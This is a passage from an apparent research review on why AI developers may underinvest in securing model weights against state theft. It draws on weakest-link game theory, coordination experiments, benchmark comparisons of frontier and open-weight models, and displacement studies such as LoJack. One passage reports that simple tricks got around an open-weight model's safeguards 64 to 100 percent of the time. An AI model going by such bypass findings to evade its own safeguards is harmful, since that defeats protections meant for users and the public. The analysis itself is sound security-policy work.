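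The answer could be different if a theft did little harm beyond the victim's lost investment, or if too many companies had dangerous models to protect them all. In this model, fully protecting every developer is worthwhile if the combined private and public losses from one theft exceed nc. At $2 billion each, protecting three developers is worthwhile only if those losses exceed $6 billion. With ten developers the threshold is $20 billion, so the $11 billion loss in the table would not be enough. Bier similarly concludes that target-by-target defense works only when there are few valuable targets. Limiting how many companies hold a dangerous model could therefore be as valuable as improving security at each of them.

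External harm can also justify only a limited amount of extra security spending. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, calculated that external losses raise a firm's best level of security spending by at most 37 percent of the expected external loss. If C has a 0.7 chance of losing its weights and the theft would do $10 billion of harm to others, the expected external loss is $7 billion, and the limit on extra spending is about $2.6 billion. But Gordon and colleagues model a firm on its own. If the state would steal from A instead, most of that $2.6 billion would do very little to protect the public.

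Nobody seems to have published a model in which several AI developers are alternative targets for theft. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) has an attacker who may decide not to attack, but only one defender. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), an AI lab moves first, but its decision is about releasing a model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) has competing labs that ignore some of the danger they create for others, but that danger comes from developing AI too quickly.

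Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, come closer to the case of AI developers. They model an attacker facing many AI agents that run on the same underlying model, and find that separate parties linked by contagion spend too little on preventing irreversible harm. But their targets are users of AI in finance, and a developer's weights don't spread from one company to the next as an infection does. The argument that AI developers spend too little therefore rests on general models and a judgment about the size of the external harm.

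### More than one attack

Most of these models let the attacker strike only once. Bier's reasons are that an attack might use up the attacker's resources or allow the defender to find and disable the attacker. Both reasons fit a terrorist cell better than an intelligence service. If an operation fails, a service may lose some of its tools and face a diplomatic dispute, but it will still be operating the next month. The single-attack assumption fits the rare OC5 operations better.

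Suppose the state can attack two of the three developers, or all of them, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The overall risk is then:

| Developers that cut their figure to 0.1 | One attack | Two attacks | Three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| A only | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.865 |
| C only | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| All three | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

If the state attacks everyone, the chance that all three attempts fail is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the overall risk is 0.94. A's cut alone lowers this to 0.865. A's spending now benefits the public, but only slightly, because the state will probably get a model from B or C anyway.

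In general, when the state tries every developer, the value of A's improvement is the reduction in A's own risk multiplied by the chance that the attempts on all the others fail. With B and C as they are, that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. If B and C had already cut their risks to 0.1 each, the same improvement would be worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. When a company improves its security before its rivals do, most of the public benefit may therefore come later, when they catch up.

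These figures are based on the assumption that one stolen model does all the harm. If each theft does separate harm, perhaps because the state learns something different from each model, the expected number of thefts matters more than the chance of at least one. A's cut lowers that number from 1.8 to 1.3. The public then gets the full benefit of A's security, even if A's rivals remain easy to steal from.

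Assuming independence probably overstates the benefit of A's cut, however. The developers may use the same software, and a state that finds a flaw in it may get into several of them at once. In the extreme case, any attack that would succeed against A would also succeed against C. The overall risk from attacking all three would then be only 0.7, and A's cut would again change nothing. The actual figures probably lie between that case and the table.

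A failed attempt might also warn the other developers. Suppose the state attacks C first and, if it fails, A and B go on alert and become half as likely to lose their weights. The overall risk would then be about 0.84. A game with only one attack leaves out this benefit of detection.

A's security can be irrelevant even if the state attacks more than once, because the state can attack C both times. If each attempt on C has an independent 0.7 chance of success, two attempts on C give the state a 0.91 chance of getting a model, compared with 0.88 from trying C and A once each. In practice, C would probably fix any weakness it noticed after the first attempt, which would give the state more reason to try another developer. The relevant evidence is therefore whether states attack several rival organizations, not whether they attack repeatedly.

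### What the attacker can see

All of these calculations assume that the state knows each developer's weaknesses exactly. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) point out in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* that results in this kind of game are very sensitive to that assumption. The defenders tend to make several targets equally attractive, so a tiny error about one of them can shift the attack to another. Mutzari and colleagues instead model an attacker who usually picks one of the best targets but sometimes doesn't, so that small changes in security have small effects.

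Suppose the state makes one attack and picks C half the time, A 30 percent of the time and B 20 percent of the time. The overall risk is 0.63. What A's cut to 0.1 achieves now depends on how strongly the state reacts to it:

- If the state doesn't notice, the risk falls to 0.48, because 30 percent of attacks still go to A and most of them now fail.
- If the state notices enough to pick A only 10 percent of the time, and divides the other attacks between C and B in the same ratio as before, the risk falls to 0.59.
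- If the state avoids A completely, the risk rises slightly to 0.64, since every attack now goes to a developer that is easier to rob than A.

A's security therefore benefits the public most when the state can't see it, which makes field evidence on hidden protection especially relevant. Yet Bier and colleagues found that the defender in their model does better by making its defenses public. That defender is responsible for every target, so it can use the announcement to steer an attacker away from the targets where an attack would do the most damage. A developer that advertises its own security may also steer the state away, but it can't control which rival the state picks next and has little reason to care.

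## Laboratory experiments on weakest-link cooperation

In theory, a group that shares a weakest-link good can settle at many levels of effort, so economists have paid people to play weakest-link games to find out which level they reach. In most of these experiments, all players have the same costs and there is no attacker, so the results are mainly evidence about whether companies could keep to a common standard.

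### Large groups and pairs

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked groups of 14 to 16 people to play a game for ten rounds. In each round, every player picked a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of these experiments, reprint the payoff table. In dollars per round, each player earned

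0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

These are the payoffs for four of the seven choices:

| Own number | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | – | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | – | – | – | 0.70 |

Everyone does best if all choose 7, and nobody can then gain by choosing a lower number. Yet *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) reports that after the third round the lowest number was 1 in all seven groups. In some sessions, van Huyck and colleagues then removed the charge for choosing high numbers, and players quickly moved to 7. When the charge was restored, the groups fell back to the lowest numbers.

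Pairs did far better. Of 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached 7. Players who got a new random partner each round did not manage this.

The payoffs help explain why group size matters so much. Moving from 1 to 7 gains a player 60 cents if everybody else does the same, and loses 60 cents if anybody stays at 1. Moving is therefore worthwhile on average only if the chance that all the others move is above 50 percent. If the others decide independently, each one's chance of moving must be above 50 percent when there is one other player, 71 percent when there are two, and 95 percent when there are 14.

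Weber collected the results of several experiments with similar payoffs. The table gives the share of groups whose lowest number was 7 or 1 in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest was 7 | Lowest was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

A handful of AI developers would be a group of three to six, and results go from mixed to poor as groups grow across that range. Hirshleifer's optimism about his islanders seems justified mainly for pairs.

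*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) compared the three rules for combining contributions, in games that Gillet and Van Vugt describe as two-player. Harrison and Hirshleifer expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The results strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn. When they moved at the same time, players got only part of the way to the ideal outcome. If this applies to companies, developers may find it easier to agree on a common level of protection than on who should pay for the best team of investigators.

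### Growing a group slowly

Weber thought large groups might succeed if they started small. He used the same game with every payoff 40 cents lower, so players could lose money. Five groups started with 12 people and played 12 rounds, and in all five the lowest number chosen fell to 1.

Twelve other groups started with two people and grew to 12 over 22 rounds, almost always by one person at a time. In nine of them, newcomers had seen the lowest number from every earlier round. Five of the nine kept the lowest number at 3 or above for at least two rounds after reaching full size, and three of those five were at 7. In the other three, newcomers knew nothing about earlier rounds, and the lowest number was 1 by the time each group had eight members.

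Growing a group slowly works only some of the time, but nobody had previously got a large group to choose 7 without letting people talk. This is some reason for AI developers to let two or three companies establish a security standard and admit others later, provided the newcomers can see the first companies keeping to it.

### Higher rewards

Groups that have already failed to coordinate are harder to help. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, an early version of a paper published in 2006, Brandts and Cooper (2004) studied 58 groups of four students in Cleveland and Barcelona, each of which stayed together for 30 rounds. Players chose 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours of effort at a cost of 5 points per hour, and everyone received a bonus for each hour chosen by the group member who chose the fewest.

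For the first ten rounds, the bonus was 6 points. A player who went from 0 to 10 hours lost 50 points and got back 60 only if the other three did the same. The increase was worth trying only if each of the three was at least about 94 percent likely to go along. By the tenth round, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 groups.

Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 points for most groups. Thirty-eight groups were at zero when their bonus rose. Ten rounds later, all four members were at 40 hours in 15 of those groups, while 11 groups were still at zero. Groups whose bonus stayed at 6 did not improve.

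A bigger raise did not work better. Only 7 of 24 groups reached full effort with a bonus of 14, compared with 8 of 14 groups with the smaller raises. Brandts and Cooper think the raise worked mainly as a signal, since everyone learned at the same moment that the others had a new reason to try.

Some groups kept their improvement after the bonus was cut. In one set of ten groups, the bonus went from 6 to 14 and back to 6. Eight had risen above zero before the cut. Four of those ended up lower, and the other four kept or recovered their earlier level. A temporary subsidy might therefore have a lasting effect in a small group, although the larger groups studied by van Huyck and colleagues slid back.

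These results also complicate the case for subsidizing only the weakest company. Among the 45 groups stuck at zero, 43 had more than one member at zero, so paying one member to do more would not have raised the group's minimum. Subsidizing a single laggard makes sense when the others are already doing more. If several developers are holding back because they expect the rest to, they all need a reason to do more at the same time.

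### Communication

A second experiment, Brandts and Cooper's *It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (2005), added a fifth player as manager, whose profit rose with the lowest effort of the four employees. The manager chose a bonus between 6 and 15 points and in some sessions could also send messages. The employees couldn't talk to one another and saw only the lowest effort in the group.

Messages worked better than higher bonuses. The most effective types of message raised the manager's profit by more than 30 percent on average, whereas raising the bonus slightly reduced it, because the bonus cost more than the extra effort was worth. The best approach was to ask everybody for a specific high effort, point out that they would all benefit and assure them that they were well paid. When employees could write back, their most useful messages were advice on what the manager should tell the others.

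A regulator could do something similar by naming one security level and telling every developer that the others had heard the same thing. Unlike the manager, it could also penalize developers that fell short.

Messages between the players themselves can help too. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment in which players announced the number they intended to pick. The announcements weren't binding, but they made it easier for groups to agree on 7 from the start. In another experiment, charging players a fixed fee to take part overcame the problem completely, perhaps because nobody expected the others to pay and then pick a number that guaranteed a loss. Weber is less optimistic about large groups, citing two studies in which they struggled even with communication.

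Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. That seems too strong for groups whose members can't see what the others are doing, but it is a reasonable guess for a few companies that deal with one another for years and can check one another's promises.

### Adding an attacker

In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) had participants play the attacker as well as the defender. They paid 96 students to play 40 rounds in pairs, with a new partner each round. The defender had four targets and won 200 tokens only by keeping all of them. The attacker needed to take only one to win a prize, which was 40 tokens in half the rounds and 80 in the other half. Both decided at the same time how many tokens to spend on each target, and neither got back what they spent.

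Under one rule, whoever spent more on a target won it. The attacker's best plan is then to attack at most one target, picked at random, and spend an unpredictable amount on it. Attackers roughly followed this plan, attacking at most one target 89 percent of the time when the prize was small and 81 percent when it was large.

Under the other rule, a player's chance of winning a target equaled the player's share of all the tokens spent on it. Here the attacker should spread tokens evenly over all four targets. With the small prize, the theory predicts that the defender will spend about 16 tokens on each target and the attacker about 3.2. The attacker then has a one in six chance of winning each target and a 52 percent chance of winning at least one. If the attacker put all of its tokens on one target instead, the 52 percent chance would fall to 44 percent.

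But attackers mostly ignored this. With the small prize, they attacked at most one target 54 percent of the time and all four 24 percent of the time. With the large prize, the figures were 51 and 32 percent. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally concentrate on the number of targets they need, which was one.

It is less clear how much attackers lost by attacking only one target. Excluding attackers who spent far too much, Kovenock and colleagues estimate that with the small prize, attacking one target earned 3.83 tokens per round and attacking all four earned 6.66. With everyone included, the figures were 2.84 and 3.13, and with the large prize the single-target attackers earned very slightly more.

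Defenders followed the predictions more closely. They usually protected every target, because saving three out of four was worth nothing. When the attacker's prize was large and the higher spender always won, the theory predicts that defenders will give up on all four targets 37.5 percent of the time, and they did so in 30 percent of rounds. On average, both sides spent more than they should have, by 21 to 47 percent when higher spending only improved the odds of winning and by about 10 to 22 percent when the higher spender always won.

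The defender's position in this experiment is close to the public's if the theft of any one developer's model causes the full harm. It is very different from a developer's position, because one person controlled all four targets and no target could gain by sending the attacker to another. The attacker also couldn't see the defenses before choosing, so the experiment doesn't test displacement. It does give some support to models that assume a single attack, since people who need only one success tend to attack one target even when attacking several would be better. A state intelligence service may be less likely to make this mistake, because it has more people, more time and better advice than a student in an experiment.

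### From students to AI developers

AI developers have some advantages over the students in most of these games. There are few of them, they can talk to each other, they meet the same rivals year after year, and governments can suggest a common target. A developer with better security than its rivals may also avoid a theft, whereas effort above the group's lowest is wasted in Van Huyck's game. A collapse to the lowest level is therefore less likely among developers than among groups of students of the same size.

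Secrecy puts developers at a serious disadvantage, however. Players in van Huyck's game could work out the group's lowest number from each round's earnings, and Weber wrote it on a board. A developer may not learn how weak its weakest rival's security is until after a theft, if even then. Brandts and Cooper found that groups were much less likely to recover from low effort when members could see only the lowest effort and not everyone's. Independent audits could supply some of this information. Trial and error is a poor substitute, because a company can't get a stolen model back the way a group of students can recover from a bad round.

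The players in these cooperation games also had equal costs, so they all wanted the same outcome and only had to trust each other to choose it. Suppose that three people play van Huyck's game and one of them pays 25 cents for each step up instead of 10. A step up by the whole group returns only 20 cents to each player, so this person will choose 1 whatever the others promise. A subsidy of slightly more than 5 cents per step could change that. If a developer has weak security because security costs it too much, it needs money or a legal requirement more than reassurance about what other developers will do.

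The experiments also involved no harm to anyone outside the laboratory when a group ended up at 1. Better communication would at most raise developers' security to the level that suits the companies, which may be far too low for the public. It could even lower security. Talking helps the players in a weakest-link game because they all want a higher minimum, but developers who mainly want to avoid being the easiest target could use the same conversations to agree to spend less, as the model of Lou and colleagues implies.

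## Measurements of how interchangeable frontier models are

The weakest-link argument assumes that a state could get what it wants by stealing any leading developer's model. Several organizations now compare AI models every few weeks, and the leading developers' models get similar scores. But these scores average over many abilities, and a state may want a model for only one of them.

### The leading developers

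The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic then took the lead with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a November issue of the same newsletter.

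Epoch AI gave OpenAI's best model a score of about 159 in late April, so the top score rose by around 15 points in six and a half months. At that rate, a five-point lead is roughly two months of progress.

Epoch also estimates a 72 percent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5, and a 99 percent chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored only three points lower in October. A three-point difference is therefore probably real, though it might not matter to a spy.

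The ranking also changes quickly. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index on October 27, Opus 5.5 scored 58 points, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Gemini 4 Argon 50. Three weeks later, the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model, scored 60, about two points below GPT-6.2 Astra.

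An operation against a well-protected developer could take a year or more, and a state planning one can't know which developer will be ahead when it gets in. The top developers therefore look more alike to the state than they do in any one day's ranking, and it has a reason to try to get into several of them.

### Models anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so a state can get those models without stealing them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these open-weight models trail proprietary ones by finding when a proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Fable 5.2 had 368 points, and Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

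The lag seems to be longer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and an attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the network it only got as far as a model almost seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos.

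| Source | What was compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | A long attack on a network | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability across several tests | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos | About 7 months |

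Even these figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. In its October index, Artificial Analysis based 60 percent of the score on tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train their models on. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind the leader in the old version of the index and 12 points behind in the new one. Nobody could download Kimi K3.1 Pro until November, and the best models that people could already download were 26 points behind.

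*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference may come from the testing. People who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse. Artificial Analysis also changed the subjects of its tests, and the open models did especially badly on the new science tasks.

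Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff might do. Mantell and Stewart report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place, while the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. A thief who wanted a general-purpose assistant could probably choose either of the top two, but would notice that an open-weight model was worse.

### Strengths in one field

Similar averages can hide large differences in particular subjects. Six models each came first on at least one of the nine tests in the October index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro won one of the two coding tests. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, three points below Fable 5.1. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also found Astra's successor weak at software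 engineering, even though it came first overall on the paper's test of valuable work in 11 fields, from chip design to biology.

A state attacker that wanted a model for hacking could have used either Anthropic's or OpenAI's in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's hacking index and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 162. AISI counts both models' gains in hacking ability among the largest it has seen. By October, Anthropic's small lead was gone, with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 171.

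Customers may not see all of this ability. OpenAI said in September that Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If OpenAI is only restricting access to abilities that are in the weights, someone who stole the weights would get those abilities too. Buying a subscription, or training another model on the public version's answers, would then be a poorer substitute for theft than the public scores suggest.

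### Models that stay inside the company

The most valuable weights may belong to models that nobody outside the company can test. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described one such model, "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic found the model noticeably better at many internal tasks and used it heavily for coding, generating data and autonomous work. The improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

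Model 2 shows that the best model a company sells can be weaker than the best one it has. It doesn't show that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, which may also have unreleased models. Two developers that seem two months apart from their released models could be level internally, or half a year apart.

Anthropic itself had trouble measuring the difference. It said in its report that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in ability, which made it less confident in its assessment than before. If a developer can't measure its own model precisely, a foreign intelligence service will find it very hard to compare the unreleased models of three or four companies. It may have to rely on public rankings, rumors and its spies' reports. A service that can't tell the models apart would have more reason to target the company that is easiest to steal from.

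### The cryptography discovery

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about what some of their unreleased models could do. While testing them, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

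This is probably the best public evidence on how similar unreleased models are. As far as outsiders can tell, two rival developers had models with the rare ability to find such weaknesses at about the same time, though both are keeping the exact dates secret. A state that wanted a model for this kind of work could apparently have stolen one from either developer.

The statement does not specify whether the companies found the same weaknesses or how much help the models needed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes earlier attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, which the company's researchers discovered using Mythos Preview. A thief with only the weights might also need good cryptographers, and would have to work out methods that both companies are withholding.

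Rare abilities also reduce the number of useful targets. Suppose developers A and B have a model that can find such weaknesses and C doesn't. C may have the worst security, but a state that wants this ability wouldn't get it by stealing C's model. The weakest-link argument then applies only to A and B, and improving the security of the weaker one would help the public even if C did nothing.

A state might also prefer to steal the findings. A written description of a weakness could be far smaller than a model, and reading it wouldn't require AI chips. If A and B found different weaknesses, a state would have reason to steal from both. The findings will lose value as people adopt the new standards, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Messages that a state had already recorded could stay exposed for longer, if the weaknesses allow anyone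 to read them.

### What the thief wants

Whether one developer's weights can replace another's depends on what the state plans to do with them. The table gives a rough judgment for each of five aims.

| Aim | Are the leaders' models close substitutes? | Would a free model do? |
|---|---|---|
| Run a capable model for coding, analysis or hacking | Yes, for most tasks | Often, after some months |
| Train it further for a special purpose | Yes, if the state can run either one | Often |
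| Speed up the state's own AI research | Perhaps, but unreleased models are worth more | Partly |
| Learn what a particular rival can do | No | No |
| Get an ability that few models have | Only among developers that have it | Not at first |

The weakest-link argument applies best when a state wants to steal a model to run it. It applies nearly as well when the state wants to train the model further, because it will change whichever model it steals by removing refusals or adding its own data. For further training, a free model is a serious alternative to a stolen one, since anyone can adapt it openly without risking a diplomatic crisis or having to guess how the developer's software worked.

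In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee says the most valuable model to steal is an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. In his example, a country that is behind tries to catch up by stealing a model that makes a company's researchers five times as productive. He thinks a model that doesn't speed up research may be much less worth stealing. A small difference between two developers' unreleased models could matter a great deal to a thief who wants to catch up, since the thief would use the stolen model to help build the next one.

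A state that wants to understand a rival can't substitute another developer's model for the one the rival uses. Suppose an American agency relies on OpenAI's model to find intruders in its network. A foreign intelligence service with a copy could practice evading the model in private until it found a way. Anthropic's weights would be of little use for that, however easy they were to steal. Weak security at OpenAI's competitors therefore wouldn't reduce the protection that OpenAI's security gives the agency.

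### Chips and software

Running a stolen model also takes computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. China's share is probably more than enough to run a model for an intelligence service, but other states have much less.

A shortage of chips can remove much of a frontier model's advantage. Many models can spend more or less time on a problem, and in the October index Opus 5.5 scored 58 points at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost a tenth as much per task. The lower score was 11 points below that of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A state with only enough chips to run a stolen copy of Opus 5.5 at the lowest setting would have got a better model by waiting a few days and downloading Kimi for free.

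Cost could also change which developer a state prefers to steal from. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55, 3 points below Opus 5.5, at about an eighth of the cost per task. That comparison uses the prices customers pay, so it is only a rough guide to how much computing each model needs. Still, a state with few chips might prefer to steal Sol.

The thief would also need the right software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count ways of running a model efficiently among a developer's research secrets, along with the "scaffolding" that helps it do more. Someone who steals only the weights may have to rebuild both. This would be easier for engineers who already run large models, and harder if the original developer used chips that the thief doesn't have, such as Google's custom AI chips.

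### How quickly stolen weights lose value

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and described it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, GLM-5.3 could also build such attacks, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anyone could download GLM-5.3, and in simulated tests simple tricks got around its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

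GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index, slightly below the older Mythos Preview's 165. But Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't reached users yet. Epoch's researchers couldn't get it to do the same to Chrome.

A state that stole Mythos Preview in April would therefore have had roughly a five-month head start. That could still have been very valuable, because the state could have spent those months exploiting vulnerabilities that defenders hadn't found or fixed, and it might have been able to stay inside networks after the fixes arrived. The head start would have been worth less if the state had needed most of that time to get the model running.

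Banerjee argues that if free models are only a couple of months behind, stolen weights can't be worth much, since a buyer could wait. This is persuasive for resale and most ordinary uses, but less so for hacking, where the lag is longer, and hardly at all for an unreleased model with an ability that no free model has yet. The lag could also grow. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 came close within a few months, but open-weight models may not catch up as quickly after the next jump.

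Freely downloadable models also limit what any developer's security can achieve. If one of them can already do what a state wants, the weakest link for that purpose is the company that published it, and extra protection at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google won't help. Security at those three companies protects the public only from capabilities that their models have and the downloadable ones lack. That gap is about three months of progress on public tests and larger on private tests, and nobody outside the companies knows how much their unreleased models add to it.

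### Are research secrets harder to replace?

Methods may be worth more than weights to a state that wants to build its own frontier models. Banerjee thinks stolen weights would reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it, unless the developer had trained the model on its internal documents. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already taken many of the developer's secrets.

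Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a year of improvement in methods had roughly the same effect as tripling the number of chips. If a Chinese developer's methods were a year behind and its disadvantage in chips matched the two countries' shares, or about 7 to 1, its total disadvantage would be about 22 to 1. Stealing the methods would bring this back to 7 to 1.

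A state that has stolen one frontier model's weights usually gains little from stealing those of an equally capable model, but methods from two companies can complement each other. If one company has found a better way to clean its data and another has a better training algorithm, a thief could use both, so a state would have reason to keep stealing after its first success.

How often this is true depends on how much the companies' methods overlap, which outsiders can't measure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have close scores because they know mostly the same things, or because they reached similar results in different ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks before somebody else discovers them, while others may stay valuable for years. A secret that every leading developer has discovered is as interchangeable as their weights, and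 the state can get it from whichever developer guards it worst.

The company worst at guarding its research secrets may not be the worst at guarding its weights, because people can give away some of the best ideas in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights but only SL2 for its methods. The experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, from amateurs up. If they are right, a state seeking research secrets might not need to find the weakest developer, because it could get some from all of them.

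## Field studies of displacement and of visible and hidden protection

In models where an attacker chooses among targets, protecting one target sends the attacker to another. Researchers have tested this assumption by studying car thieves, burglars and terrorists, and found that the effect depends a great deal on whether the attacker can see which targets are protected.

### Private reasons to buy protection

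Clotfelter (1978), in *Private security and the public safety*, pointed out that one victim's reasons for preventing crime can differ from those of victims as a group. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, developed this into a model of many identical households. Each household spends x dollars on protection, and a thief breaks in with probability p and takes s(x). A thief can see iron bars on the windows from the street but finds out about a safe only once inside.

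A household that buys a safe benefits only because a thief who breaks in takes less. Iron bars also reduce what a thief takes, and they send some thieves to other houses, which Shavell calls the diversion effect. If every household buys a safe, theft pays less everywhere, so thieves commit fewer thefts. A household acting alone ignores this deterrence effect because one safe barely changes what thieves expect to find.

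Households keep spending until another dollar of protection saves them only a dollar:

- One household choosing hidden protection: −p × s′(x) = 1
- One household choosing visible protection: −p₁ × s(x) − p × s′(x) = 1
- All households choosing together: −p′(x) × s(x) − p × s′(x) = 1

Here s′(x) is the change in what the thief takes for each extra dollar of protection. The chance of a break-in changes by p₁ when only one household spends more, and by p′(x) when they all do. Because the first condition has no term for this change in the chance of a break-in, households buy less hidden protection than they would choose as a group. They may buy too much or too little visible protection, depending on whether diversion or deterrence is stronger.

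Shavell doesn't count the stolen property itself as a cost to society, since the thief gains what the victim loses. This approach doesn't suit model weights, because it leaves out the harm to third parties.

With only a few developers, one company's hidden protection noticeably reduces a state's chance of success, but the company gets little of the benefit. Suppose a state attacks one of three developers at random and succeeds 60 percent of the time. A theft costs the victim $1 billion and the public $10 billion. Developer A can halve the chance that an attack on it succeeds.

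If the state can't see the improvement, A saves $100 million on average. The overall chance of a theft falls from 60 to 50 percent, which saves the public $1 billion. If the state can see the improvement and attacks another developer instead, A saves $200 million, but the overall chance of a theft stays at 60 percent and the public saves nothing. A would therefore pay twice as much for a visible improvement as for a hidden one.

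### A hidden tracker in American cars

LoJack is a small radio transmitter inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Cook and MacDonald (2011), in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, note that the manufacturer prohibits any outward sign of the device, so a thief can't tell which cars have one.

In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) studied how car theft changed as LoJack spread from Massachusetts in 1986 to 12 markets by 1994. According to the lecture slides *Lojack*, their data covered 57 large cities from 1981 to 1994 and included local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population.

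*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (NBER, 1997) reports that three LoJacks in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Car theft also fell in the rest of the state, though less sharply, and other crimes hardly changed. If thieves had moved to the suburbs or taken up burglary, those figures should have risen.

Five years after LoJack was introduced in an area, only about 2 percent of cars there had it. That was enough to put professional thieves at risk because they steal so many cars. If 3 percent of cars have the device, a thief who takes 100 cars a year has a 95 percent chance of taking at least one with a tracker. The police can then follow it to the "chop shop" where the thief's associates strip cars for parts. In Los Angeles, police used LoJack to break up 53 of these shops.

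Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas, one more LoJack device brought society benefits worth as much as 15 times its cost. Buyers got less than a tenth of the total benefit, so people bought far too few.

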